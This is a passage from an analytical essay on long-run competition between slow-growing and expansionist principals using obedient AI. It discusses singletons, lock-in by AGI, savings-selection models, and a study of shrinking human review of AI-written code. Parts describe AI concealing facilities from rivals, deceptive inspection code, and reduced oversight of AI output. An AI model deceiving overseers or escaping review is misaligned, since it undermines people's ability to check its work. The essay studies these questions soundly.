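The balance can last only if *m* is below 1, because each contestant fights the next round with resources it won in the last. Suppose two contestants start with 60% and 40%, and each uses the same fraction of its holdings to fight. If *m* is 2, the larger one has 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If *m* is 0.5, its share falls to 55%, 53% and then 51%, so the weaker one catches up. The balance also requires each contestant's income to stay above the minimum it needs to survive.

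Even a stable balance favours those who fight harder. If one contestant always devotes twice as large a fraction of its resources to fighting as the other, it eventually holds twice the other's resources when *m* is 0.5 and sixteen times as much when *m* is 0.8. A peaceful principal could survive beside such a neighbour and still end up with far less than its original share.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, found that the balance can hold even when *m* is above 1 if each side is a group whose members must be willing to contribute. Each member would rather let the others do the fighting, so the group fights less. An army of obedient robots wouldn't have that problem. Hirshleifer's original model, which treats each side as a single actor, may therefore fit principals with AI armies better than it fits human nations. If so, slow growers depend heavily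 on fighting being indecisive, which depends on how easy it is to defend territory.

Two sides may fight even when both know that a peaceful division would leave them better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell traced this to rapid shifts in power. A side that expects to become stronger can't convincingly promise not to use that strength later, so the side that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can.

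Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute land that yields $10 billion a year, and that future income loses 5% of its value per year of delay. The land is then worth $200 billion, and a war would destroy a tenth of that. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 70% of $180 billion, or $126 billion. From next year on, its chance will be only 30%. The rising state could then expect $126 billion from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving its rival at most $74 billion, which is worth about $70 billion today. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's $10 billion, peace is worth only about $80 billion to the declining state, so it attacks.

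If the declining state's chance of winning fell by only one percentage point, to 69%, it could take this year's $10 billion and still fight next year on nearly the same terms. Waiting would be worth about $128 billion today, slightly more than an immediate war. The two sides have time to adjust their bargain only if the change is slow.

Relative displacement, which seemed tolerable as long as everyone obeyed the law, can therefore cause a war if it happens quickly enough. Neighbours can renegotiate many times while a group grows from 1% of all resources to half over 230 years, but they have far fewer chances if it takes 23. The slow grower could be the one to attack, because it doubts that its property will be safe in 20 years, even though nobody has disputed its title. The fast grower might reassure it by making a promise that its AI systems would enforce even if it later changed its mind,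 provided the slow grower could check that the promise was genuine.

### Landholders and small states

Legal title can give little protection to a weak holder, as the treatment of indigenous landholders shows. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980, more than a century later, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, which came to more than $100 million with interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, which the government has not returned.

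Much other dispossession was legal in form from the start. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the American government divided reservations into private plots and sold much of the remaining land as surplus. Many owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. In Australia, British colonists treated inhabited land as though nobody owned it, and the High Court rejected that doctrine only in 1992. Rules for unowned resources do little to protect slow growers if their rivals decide what counts as unowned.

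Small states have fared much better since the Second World War. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal observed that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that countries have rarely disappeared since 1945. Liechtenstein and Nauru have survived although almost any neighbour could outspend them. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Exceptions include South Vietnam, and Russia has seized large parts of Ukraine since 2014 despite having promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Still, few states in this period have ceased to exist because they were small and grew slowly.

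Eighty years of safety is short compared with the centuries that displacement might take, and that safety may depend on conditions that AI would change. Conquest has been expensive partly because occupied people resist. It has also become less profitable because much of a modern country's wealth lies in the skills of people who can leave or refuse to cooperate. Robot soldiers could make an occupation cheaper, and an economy that runs on machines would have fewer workers who could strike.

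Obedient AI would protect small states in one respect, because their systems wouldn't start working for an invader. But an invader could bring its own AI and use the land, sunlight and ore it seized.

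## The view that competition itself must be limited

A small state such as Kuwait is safe from an invader only while somebody stronger is willing to help it. If one principal eventually outgrows every possible coalition, nobody can make it respect a boundary. On the last of the five views, slow growers therefore can't rely on rules that let the competition continue, and somebody has to limit the competition itself before anyone wins.

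A limit on competition can allow growth, but it must keep growth rates close together for a very long time. Suppose a group holds 1% of all resources and grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. It would hold half of all resources in about 230 years. A tax that cut its advantage to 0.1 percentage points would extend that to about 4,600 years. But if the tax lapsed after 500 years and the full advantage returned, the group would reach half about 205 years later.

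### One authority at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes the kind of authority that could impose such a limit. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence or supremacy, and it controls things like taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

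A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Even a moral code could become one if its followers favoured each other. If 90% of the world's traders adopted a code that limits growth and gave each other better terms, an expansionist who refused to join would lose its best customers and suppliers. It may therefore be better off joining even if it dislikes the code. The code can limit growth in this way only if members can catch cheats.

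A singleton could help slow growers most by changing which traits lead to growth. It could tax large fortunes more heavily without driving investment abroad, or assign new territory by lottery. Expansionists would still exist, but their love of growth would no longer win them a larger share. Bostrom also expects that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful race to settle space.

He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence. No state has ever ruled the whole world, as Assadi points out, and a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life. New technology could also make a singleton more or less likely, since better surveillance would make central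 control easier and encryption would make it harder.

### Three ways to choose the future

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition shapes it and almost nobody would have chosen it. He excludes a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied, provided the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand. He also excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections or a market. So a world in which expansionists own nearly everything wouldn't be evolutionary in his sense if the other principals had knowingly accepted that result in return for something they wanted more.

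Competition could permanently determine the future in two ways. If technology stopped changing, the practices that worked best at that point might stay dominant forever. Competition could also change what people want, so that by the time they could choose their future, they would no longer choose what their ancestors would have chosen.

Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, or several powers could agree to restrain themselves and each other. Failing both, defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

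P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't put numbers into the formula. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones failed would have to give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition nearly an 80% chance. He concludes only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

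The result needs adjusting for the chance that humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If all AI is obedient, the second danger disappears, which makes an evolutionary future more likely.

Christiano's idea is that cautious actors can copy the winning strategy. Assadi treats a similar idea as part of the third way out rather than as a fourth, because groups that compete hard for a while can stop only once they are safe from attack.

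### How a world government might form

Governments could voluntarily hand power to an international body, but today's international bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are seeking weapons, but it can't make them stop. A new religion or ideology might unite more of the world than diplomacy has. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

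A world government could also come from conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But 95% looks too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 76%.

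Even 95% might not be enough for conquest. North Korea has a far smaller economy than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul make it dangerous to attack. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

A conqueror might end the competition, but slow growers have little reason to hope for one. The conqueror would probably be whoever had grown fastest, which is the actor they wanted to restrain, and it would end the competition only after winning it. Relatedly, Bostrom says that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more equally than one that a single state or small elite creates after gaining a decisive lead.

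### Agreements without a world government

People sometimes limit competition without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. States have occasionally done something similar, as when they limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

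A boat in the wrong place is easy to see, but a state that had promised to limit its growth might hide a factory or a data centre. Rivals also have good reasons to keep secrets. The United States, for example, might like to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, but the proof might help an enemy find them. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else, might eventually help.

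Even if rivals can see what the others are doing, each may expect the others to break their promises later. Each could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it cheated. More speculatively, they could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement even if their makers no longer supported it.

Building such a machine with an enemy is risky. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that looked harmless but cheated in a nuclear inspection. The inspectors' device was supposed to show only whether an object matched a real weapon. The winning program changed how much of the data the device analysed, so that an object with a very small amount of nuclear material would pass. Using this program, a state could have handed over fakes for dismantling and kept its weapons.

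Obedient AI wouldn't solve this problem, because an AI that is honest with its principal needn't be honest with the principal's rivals. If a government asks its AI to hide a data centre, the AI will try to hide it. Assadi isn't convinced by some futurists' prediction that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, because the code of a system like today's neural networks may be about as hard to read as a brain.

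Greater wealth might make agreement easier, because most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Suppose a principal's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, and a war would give it equal chances of doubling or halving what it owns. The war would make it 25% richer on average, but no more satisfied than at peace. Any further loss, such as the death of its soldiers, would make peace the better choice. An expansionist who values every extra dollar equally would still want to fight, so the argument fails for the principals who most need restraining.

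People might also come to want the same things. Some of their disagreements may be about facts that better research could settle. There might be moral truths that everyone could discover, and even if there aren't, careful reflection might lead different people to similar values. Assadi leaves all three possibilities open. But they would mainly unite reflective principals, and an expansionist that never questions its aims would have less reason to join them.

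Competing AI companies would face many of the same difficulties if they tried to slow down together. But a short pause reduces a company's share of output much less than a lasting limit on growth does. Suppose two companies are the same size and each doubles its output every year. If one pauses for three months, its share of their combined output falls from 50% to about 46% and stays there. If it instead grows at a rate one-tenth lower than its rival's, its share falls to a third after ten years and about 3% after fifty.

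A company's willingness to pause for a few months is therefore weak evidence that anyone would accept a limit for centuries. A failure by companies to agree on a pause would also be weak evidence against such a limit, because companies can't tax or police each other and governments might step in where they had failed. A contest between companies would be more useful for testing details, such as whether rivals can tell when someone has secretly resumed work.

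### Making a limit last

Human institutions rarely keep the same aims for centuries. Their founders die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions never capture everything the founders meant. In a 2022 paper, *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do at least nearly all the economically useful work that people do. They think an institution run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

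Assadi draws on their work to explain why. AI systems don't have to age or die, and people can copy them like other software. The systems could protect their own computers against physical threats. If a system's goals drifted anyway, someone could restore an earlier version.

Copies help because they rarely fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose each stored copy of an institution's goals has a 1% chance of corruption every year. A single copy has about a 10% chance of lasting 230 years intact. If the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and repairs any that disagrees with the other two, the chance rises to about 93%. With five copies it is above 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent, because comparing the copies won't reveal a flaw they all share.

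An institution that keeps its goals can still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could survive if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore doesn't show how rivals would reach an agreement, but it suggests that slow growers might need only one good agreement.

The same technology could preserve a bad institution just as well. An expansionist dictator could use it to prevent any successor from becoming more generous. Reflective principals have a further reason to hesitate, since they don't yet know which goals they want to make permanent. They could have the institution protect only their ability to keep deciding. Someone would still have to specify what counts as deciding freely, and that rule might apply to people very unlike those who wrote it.

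### What a limit could cost

A singleton could turn out badly, and the whole civilisation would then suffer because, as Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it or intervene. Some of its people leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere and borrow foreign ideas. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no society outside it.

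Such a government might also be unusually stable. In an essay that Assadi quotes, Bryan Caplan argues that rulers of a worldwide totalitarian state could let it stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help them stay in power, since a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on only the changes that threaten them. AI that never disobeyed would also remove the danger that police or soldiers might refuse the rulers' orders.

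A good government could also decay without becoming a tyranny. Hanson compares this to how organisms, software and firms seem to deteriorate with age. Rivals normally replace an old firm that has become slow and rigid, but a singleton would have no rivals to replace it.

Carlsmith wants to limit some kinds of competition, but he is frightened by what this could involve. If locust-like agents would win an open contest, someone has to stop people from creating them or keep them from growing powerful. That might mean limits on reproduction, on settling space or on new technology. He compares such limits to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get something worse than the competition they feared.

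How much risk of tyranny is worth taking to limit competition depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose a future with a good limit is worth 100, one under a tyranny is worth 0, and one with open competition is worth 40. Trying to impose a limit is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of ending well. If the future with open competition is worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough. If a tyranny could be worth less than 0, both thresholds would rise.

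Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least for locust-like values. Such a narrow limit would leave most people free to live and compete as they liked. But a locust-like principal may look like any other ambitious one while it is small, so catching it early would require a government to inspect people's motives. A rule against specific conduct, such as burning a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, would be less intrusive but might come too late.

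Competition would continue inside a singleton. Ministries compete for money, provinces for investment and officials for promotion. Suppose an expansionist ministry has 1% of the world government's budget, and its budget grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the others'. It would control half the total in about 460 years. Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because the ministry's systems would help it argue for more money. The singleton could end up with the expansionist aims it was supposed to restrain.

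A singleton could set fixed budgets and forbid ministries to compete, but it would then have no easy way to tell which ones were doing their job. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it so that they could learn from each other's mistakes. It would then have to choose what these societies competed over. For example, a province could attract residents by governing well without gaining more votes or land.

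A singleton also could not control anyone beyond its reach. If it met an alien civilisation that had never limited competition, the problem of competition would arise again between them, and the singleton's restraint might put it at a disadvantage.

Even if competition should be limited, there may be little anyone can do to limit it. Assadi measures the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce the chance of a bad outcome, and he suspects the reduction would be small. People who think history is shaped more by competition than by leaders have the most reason both to worry about an evolutionary future and to doubt that leaders could prevent it. Assadi suggests that coordination among several powers may be a more promising political remedy than a world government, since it would at least leave people somewhere to go if one of those powers became a tyranny.

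## Whether growth rewards a love of expansion or patience

If nobody manages to limit competition, much depends on which traits it rewards. Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selfishness isn't one of them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will gather resources first, because otherwise a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself would spread unopposed. The rival will also gather resources first, so selection doesn't favour either one's values.

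Growth favours people who care about the distant future over people who don't. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care how their country is run in a hundred years will work on that rather than on the next election. Christiano wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He expected people who care today about what happens in a thousand years to have the most influence over it, and he expected preferences about one's own life to die out.

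Historically, actors that want growth for its own sake seem to have outcompeted those that want it as a means to something else. Christiano attributed this to poor planning. Animals can't work backwards from a goal centuries away, so evolution gave them urges to eat and multiply. Companies that want growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those with another purpose find it hard to expand without compromising that purpose. He hoped that people would eventually build organisations or machines that could pursue growth purely as a means. An obedient AI managing a monastery's endowment would be one example.

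### What an expansionist gains by never spending

Frank Ramsey had a similar idea about saving in 1928. He suggested that a society whose members differed in patience would split into two classes, with the thrifty living in bliss and everyone else at subsistence. Robert Becker worked out a version of this in 1980, in a model where households earn wages and can save but can't borrow against future wages.

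Suppose the most patient household discounts the future by 1% a year and the others by 4%. As long as capital earns more than 1%, the patient household keeps saving. Each new machine earns less than the last, so the return falls until it reaches 1%. The other households don't think a 1% return is worth waiting for, so they spend their savings and then live on their wages. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and if AI had driven wages to zero, the others would have nothing.

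An expansionist that never spent anything would do the same to the patient household. It would keep saving at a 1% return and push the return even lower. The patient household would then start selling its machines, so it would be displaced in absolute terms.

How fast this happens depends on how much the patient household spends. In the main example of *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), each trader's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a trader does best by spending a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, whatever return it earns. A trader that values next year's satisfaction 99% as much as this year's (a discount factor of 0.99) spends 1% of its wealth each year.

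Call the return *r* and the trader's yearly discount rate, or impatience, ρ. Its wealth grows by *r* through investment and shrinks by ρ through spending, so

patient saver's growth = *r* − ρ

expansionist's growth = *r*

expansionist's advantage = *r* − (*r* − ρ) = ρ

Savers and expansionists earn the same return, so it doesn't affect the difference in their growth rates. The wealth of a patient saver with an impatience of 0.1% a year grows only 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than that of an expansionist that spends nothing. By the share formula, an expansionist that began with 1% of all wealth would need about 4,600 years to reach half against such savers, and about 115 years against savers with an impatience of 4%.

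Faster growth makes no difference here because these savers spend a fixed fraction of their wealth. A saver with logarithmic utility and an impatience of 1% spends 1% of wealth each year, and so reinvests 80% of a 5% return but 98% of a 50% return. Owners who instead spend a fixed fraction of their income, such as half of each year's return, fall behind faster as returns rise.

For a logarithmic saver, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, but for many people that value may fall faster. If doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter, the saver's wealth grows at only half of *r* − ρ, because someone who expects to be far richer later has less reason to save. The table gives the years an expansionist needs to go from 1% of all wealth to half against each kind of saver.

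| Savers' impatience | Doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to | Years at a 5% return | Years at a 50% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | a half | 4,595 | 4,595 |
| 0.1% | a quarter | 180 | 18 |
| 4% | a half | 115 | 115 |
| 4% | a quarter | 102 | 17 |

Patience therefore does little to protect someone whose wants are nearly satisfied. In a fast-growing economy, the very patient saver in the second row falls behind almost as quickly as the impatient saver in the fourth.

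At the other extreme are people who think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last, so whenever the return is higher than their impatience, they do best to save everything. Their wealth then grows exactly as fast as the expansionist's. They will fall behind once they start spending their savings to create happy lives, which was the purpose of saving.

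Firms that pay out their profits may also be at a disadvantage. Blume and Easley cite Dutta and Radner's finding that firms maximising the expected value of their future dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms following other rules have some chance of lasting forever. This is less of a disadvantage for the owners than for the firm, because the owners have received the dividends and can invest them elsewhere.

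### Patience and accurate beliefs

Wealth also changes hands when people bet against each other, as they do whenever one investor buys shares that another thinks are overpriced. The question for Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, was who would survive such betting in the long run. They first assumed complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on patience and on the accuracy of people's beliefs. When the same random process repeats independently each year, a trader's prospects come down to one number:

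survival index = log(discount factor) − error of beliefs

The error is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's true probability and the probability the trader gives it. The error is zero only if the trader has every probability right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

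Suppose two logarithmic traders bet on a fair coin once a year. One knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.96. The other is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, but thinks heads has a 62% chance. Each divides its savings between heads and tails in the proportions it thinks likely, so the patient trader bets 1.24 times as large a fraction of its savings on heads as the first trader does, and 0.76 times as large a fraction on tails. After one head and one tail, these bets have multiplied its relative wealth by 1.24 × 0.76, or about 0.94. But it has also saved more, which multiplies its relative wealth by (0.99 ÷ 0.96)², or about 1.06. The two effects almost exactly cancel out. If the patient trader thought heads had a 60% chance, it would eventually end up with all the wealth, and if it thought 65%, it would eventually lose everything.

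An expansionist that spends nothing behaves as if its discount factor were 1. In the Blume and Easley model, a trader with the highest savings rate and correct beliefs eventually owns all the wealth, so this expansionist wins if its beliefs are accurate. But its survival index is only 0.001 higher than that of an equally well-informed saver with a discount factor of 0.999. It would lose that lead if it believed a fair coin had a 53% chance of landing heads. If wanting to expand makes people even slightly overconfident, their errors could outweigh the advantage of never spending.

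The model also assumes that everyone is at least slightly averse to risk, but someone who simply wants as much wealth as possible need not be. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, they would bet a fifth of their wealth each time, and their wealth would typically grow by about 2% per bet. Betting half their wealth each time would raise average wealth by 10% per bet, but only because a few lucky bettors would become enormously rich. A typical bettor would lose about 3% per bet and eventually have almost nothing.

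In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), published 16 years before Christiano's essay, Hanson drew on work by Blume and Easley to predict "very patient risk-averse" descendants. Such descendants would be quite unlike reckless conquerors, although a sensible expansionist could also follow the Kelly rule.

### Growing economies and missing markets

These results change if total resources can keep growing. A trader's tastes then matter as well as its patience and beliefs, because people whose wants are nearly satisfied save less for a richer future. If γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value (1 for a logarithmic trader, 2 if doubling consumption cuts an extra dollar's value to a quarter, 3 if it cuts it to an eighth), a formula in Blume and Easley implies that traders should be compared by

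log(discount factor) − error of beliefs − γ × the economy's growth rate

Suppose two traders have accurate beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and a γ of 3, while the other has a discount factor of 0.96 and a γ of 1. The more patient trader wins if the economy grows by 1% a year, but the less patient one wins if it grows by 2%. Much faster growth from AI would further favour people with a low γ, who keep wanting more as they get richer, including those who care little about the distant future.

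Hongjun Yan studied an economy of this kind in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008). If investors have identical preferences, those with mistaken beliefs about growth can't survive in the long run, but Yan found that their elimination is "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong can come to dominate the market. So an overconfident expansionist might do well for a very long time, or even indefinitely, despite its mistakes.

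Mistakes can even help a trader when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, mention an over-optimistic trader who saves too much and so comes to dominate. Optimists push up the price of an asset, so better-informed traders see little point in buying it and spend more of their money instead. In a complete market they could profit by betting against the optimist, but without a way to do that, they lose their share of wealth despite being right about the asset. Blume and Easley also survey an example from Beker and Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs gets driven out.

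Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy a contract today that pays out if a particular firm owns most of the asteroids in 2200. People who love expansion may also be too quick to believe that it will be profitable, and they could gain from this overconfidence in a market where nobody can bet against them.

### Selection among people who have to eat

The households in these models live forever and don't need to reproduce. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which preferences natural selection would leave in a population that had grown as large as its environment could support. They found that people would save at the golden rule rate, which gives the highest consumption that can be sustained across generations. People would act as if the welfare of future generations counted as much as their own.

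The golden rule also limits how much people save. In a hypothetical valley, output equals the square root of the stock of tools and terraces, and 5% of that stock wears out each year. If families save 30% of their output, the valley eventually produces 6 units of food a year and they eat 4.2. If they save half, it produces 10 and they eat 5. If they save 90%, it produces 18, but they eat only 1.8. Families that save half can therefore raise the most children, and a family that wanted ever more terraces would die out, although it would own more than its neighbours.

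This supports Christiano on patience and counts against the idea that selection always favours accumulating as much as possible. An expansionist that wanted more descendants rather than more terraces would choose the golden rule itself. Amundsen and Skonhoft's *Impatience to Consume and Population Growth in a Simple Agrarian Economy* similarly found that patient farming communities end up with larger populations than impatient ones because they invest more in new land and maintain it better.

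However, people save less than the theory predicts. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, a summary of Hansson and Stuart's work, notes that rich Western countries save well below the golden rule rate.

Sexual reproduction may help explain human impatience, because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that a long-run interest rate of about 2% a year is consistent with human evolution. If people discount the future at 2% a year and have logarithmic utility, the wealth of an expansionist that spends nothing grows 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs.

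Hanson expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win out once people could pass on information in other ways. A foundation with a fixed charter is already closer to asexual reproduction than a family is. Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that hunting and gathering shaped people's attitudes to time and risk. If so, today's impatience is a poor guide to which principals would do best in an economy run by machines.

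The golden rule may not restrain those principals either. A family can't turn all its food into terraces, but a firm with a robot workforce can put nearly all its output into building more robots. Consumption protects a moderate saver in Hansson and Stuart's model, but for such a firm it mostly reduces what is left to invest.

### Patient fanatics

Even if selection favours patience, patient people may not have good values. Christiano expected humanity's long-term preferences, after reflection and bargaining, to be only modestly worse than his own, judged by his own values. Crawford (2024) replies in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists have also cared about the distant future.

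Crawford illustrates the problem with a model in which groups compete for followers. At the start, 1% of people care about the long run and share Christiano's values, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest care only about the short run. The growth rates are 1.5 for Christiano's allies, 1.8 for the fanatics and 1 for everyone else, so the allies outgrow the short-sighted majority, as Christiano predicted, but the fanatics grow faster still. The allies' share peaks at about 20% after roughly eight periods, when the fanatics already make up half the population. By the fifteenth period, the fanatics make up more than nine-tenths.

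The outcome depends on the growth rates, which Crawford chose to make the point rather than estimated from data. He finds it rather implausible that one fanatical group would stay ahead forever. In another version, ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink between turns. Christiano's allies never grow as fast as the leading group, but they eventually outnumber them all because they grow steadily.

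Crawford also considers that Christiano's allies might have the higher rate because their ideas are more attractive and they are better at using technology and cooperating. But fanaticism has often spread quickly in frightened societies, and a small group willing to seize power may not need many followers. He concludes only that nobody should be confident about who will win.

His model mixes two ways a group can gain influence, getting richer and converting people. The savings models cover only the first, and they give a fanatic no advantage over an equally patient and well-informed liberal. A fanatic also isn't necessarily an expansionist, since someone who wants to build one perfect holy city may stop growing once it is finished.

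### Whether patient people think for too long

Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future would outcompete people who don't. Those who care hesitate because they see larger stakes, know they can't foresee what drastic actions will lead to, and suspect their own values might change on reflection. People with short-term goals can also reshape the future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he describes as probably caring mostly about the short term, but whose withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

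If hesitation means leaving money uninvested, it can easily cost more than patience gains. Consider a reflective principal with an impatience of 0.1% and a rival with an impatience of 2%, both with logarithmic tastes and equal wealth. When both invest, the reflective principal gains 1.9 points a year. When its money sits idle, it gives up the whole return. The time it needs to draw level again, counting from the start of the pause, is

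idle years × return ÷ difference in impatience

At a 5% return, the reflective principal takes about 2.6 years to make up for a one-year pause. At a 50% return, it takes about 26 years to make up for a one-year pause and about 263 years for a ten-year pause. If the expansionist never spends, the reflective principal can't make up the loss, because it has no advantage in patience.

Permanent scruples can cost a reflective principal as much wealth as a pause. Suppose it avoids doubtful investments and so earns a tenth less than its rival. If the rival earns 5% a year, the reflective principal's return is 0.5 percentage points lower, and its patience more than makes up the difference. If the rival earns more than 19%, the scruples reduce the reflective principal's growth by more than its patience adds.

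An obedient AI could keep investing while its principal decided how to use the wealth, but some of the hesitation Crawford describes is about the means of gaining influence.

Reflection can also correct mistakes, and the gain can make up for the growth lost while reflecting. For the trader who gave a fair coin a 62% chance of heads, learning the truth would improve its survival index by about 0.03 a year. If it had to leave its money idle for a year to learn this, it would make up the lost growth in under two years at a 5% return, but would need about 17 years at a 50% return. By then, a rival that could learn the same thing while staying invested would be far ahead.

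## What human supervision costs and what broad delegation risks

A principal that makes its AI systems wait for approval also gives up some growth, and in theory gives up more as AI gets faster. Software companies are the best place to look for this effect because they use AI more heavily than most businesses and record who wrote and approved each change.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by completed pull requests (proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025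 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Because output might have risen somewhat without AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI added about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the keenest ones may account for some of the gain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

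The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. It coped mostly by having AI review more of them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

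These figures give a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost under stricter supervision. By April 2026, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89). If the company had insisted that people review 89% of them, and its reviewers couldn't have done any more, its output would have risen 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold. If it had insisted on written comments as often as before, output would have risen only about 1.7-fold. The company could have asked more people to review, so the loss might have been smaller.

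The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, which suggests that lighter human review did no obvious harm. But reversals mostly reveal mistakes that somebody notices quickly. They are weak evidence about hidden security flaws or code that nobody understands any more, and almost no evidence about rare disasters. A company with a 5% chance of disaster each year would have a 96% chance of getting through those ten months without one.

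### More code than software

Writing more code doesn't necessarily make a company grow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of tool added to a developer's original output.

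| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Altogether, the tools raised commits by about 180% but releases by only about 30%. Customers may have gained even less. Developers published more new apps on four large online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four.

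Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete results, a standard formula of this kind is

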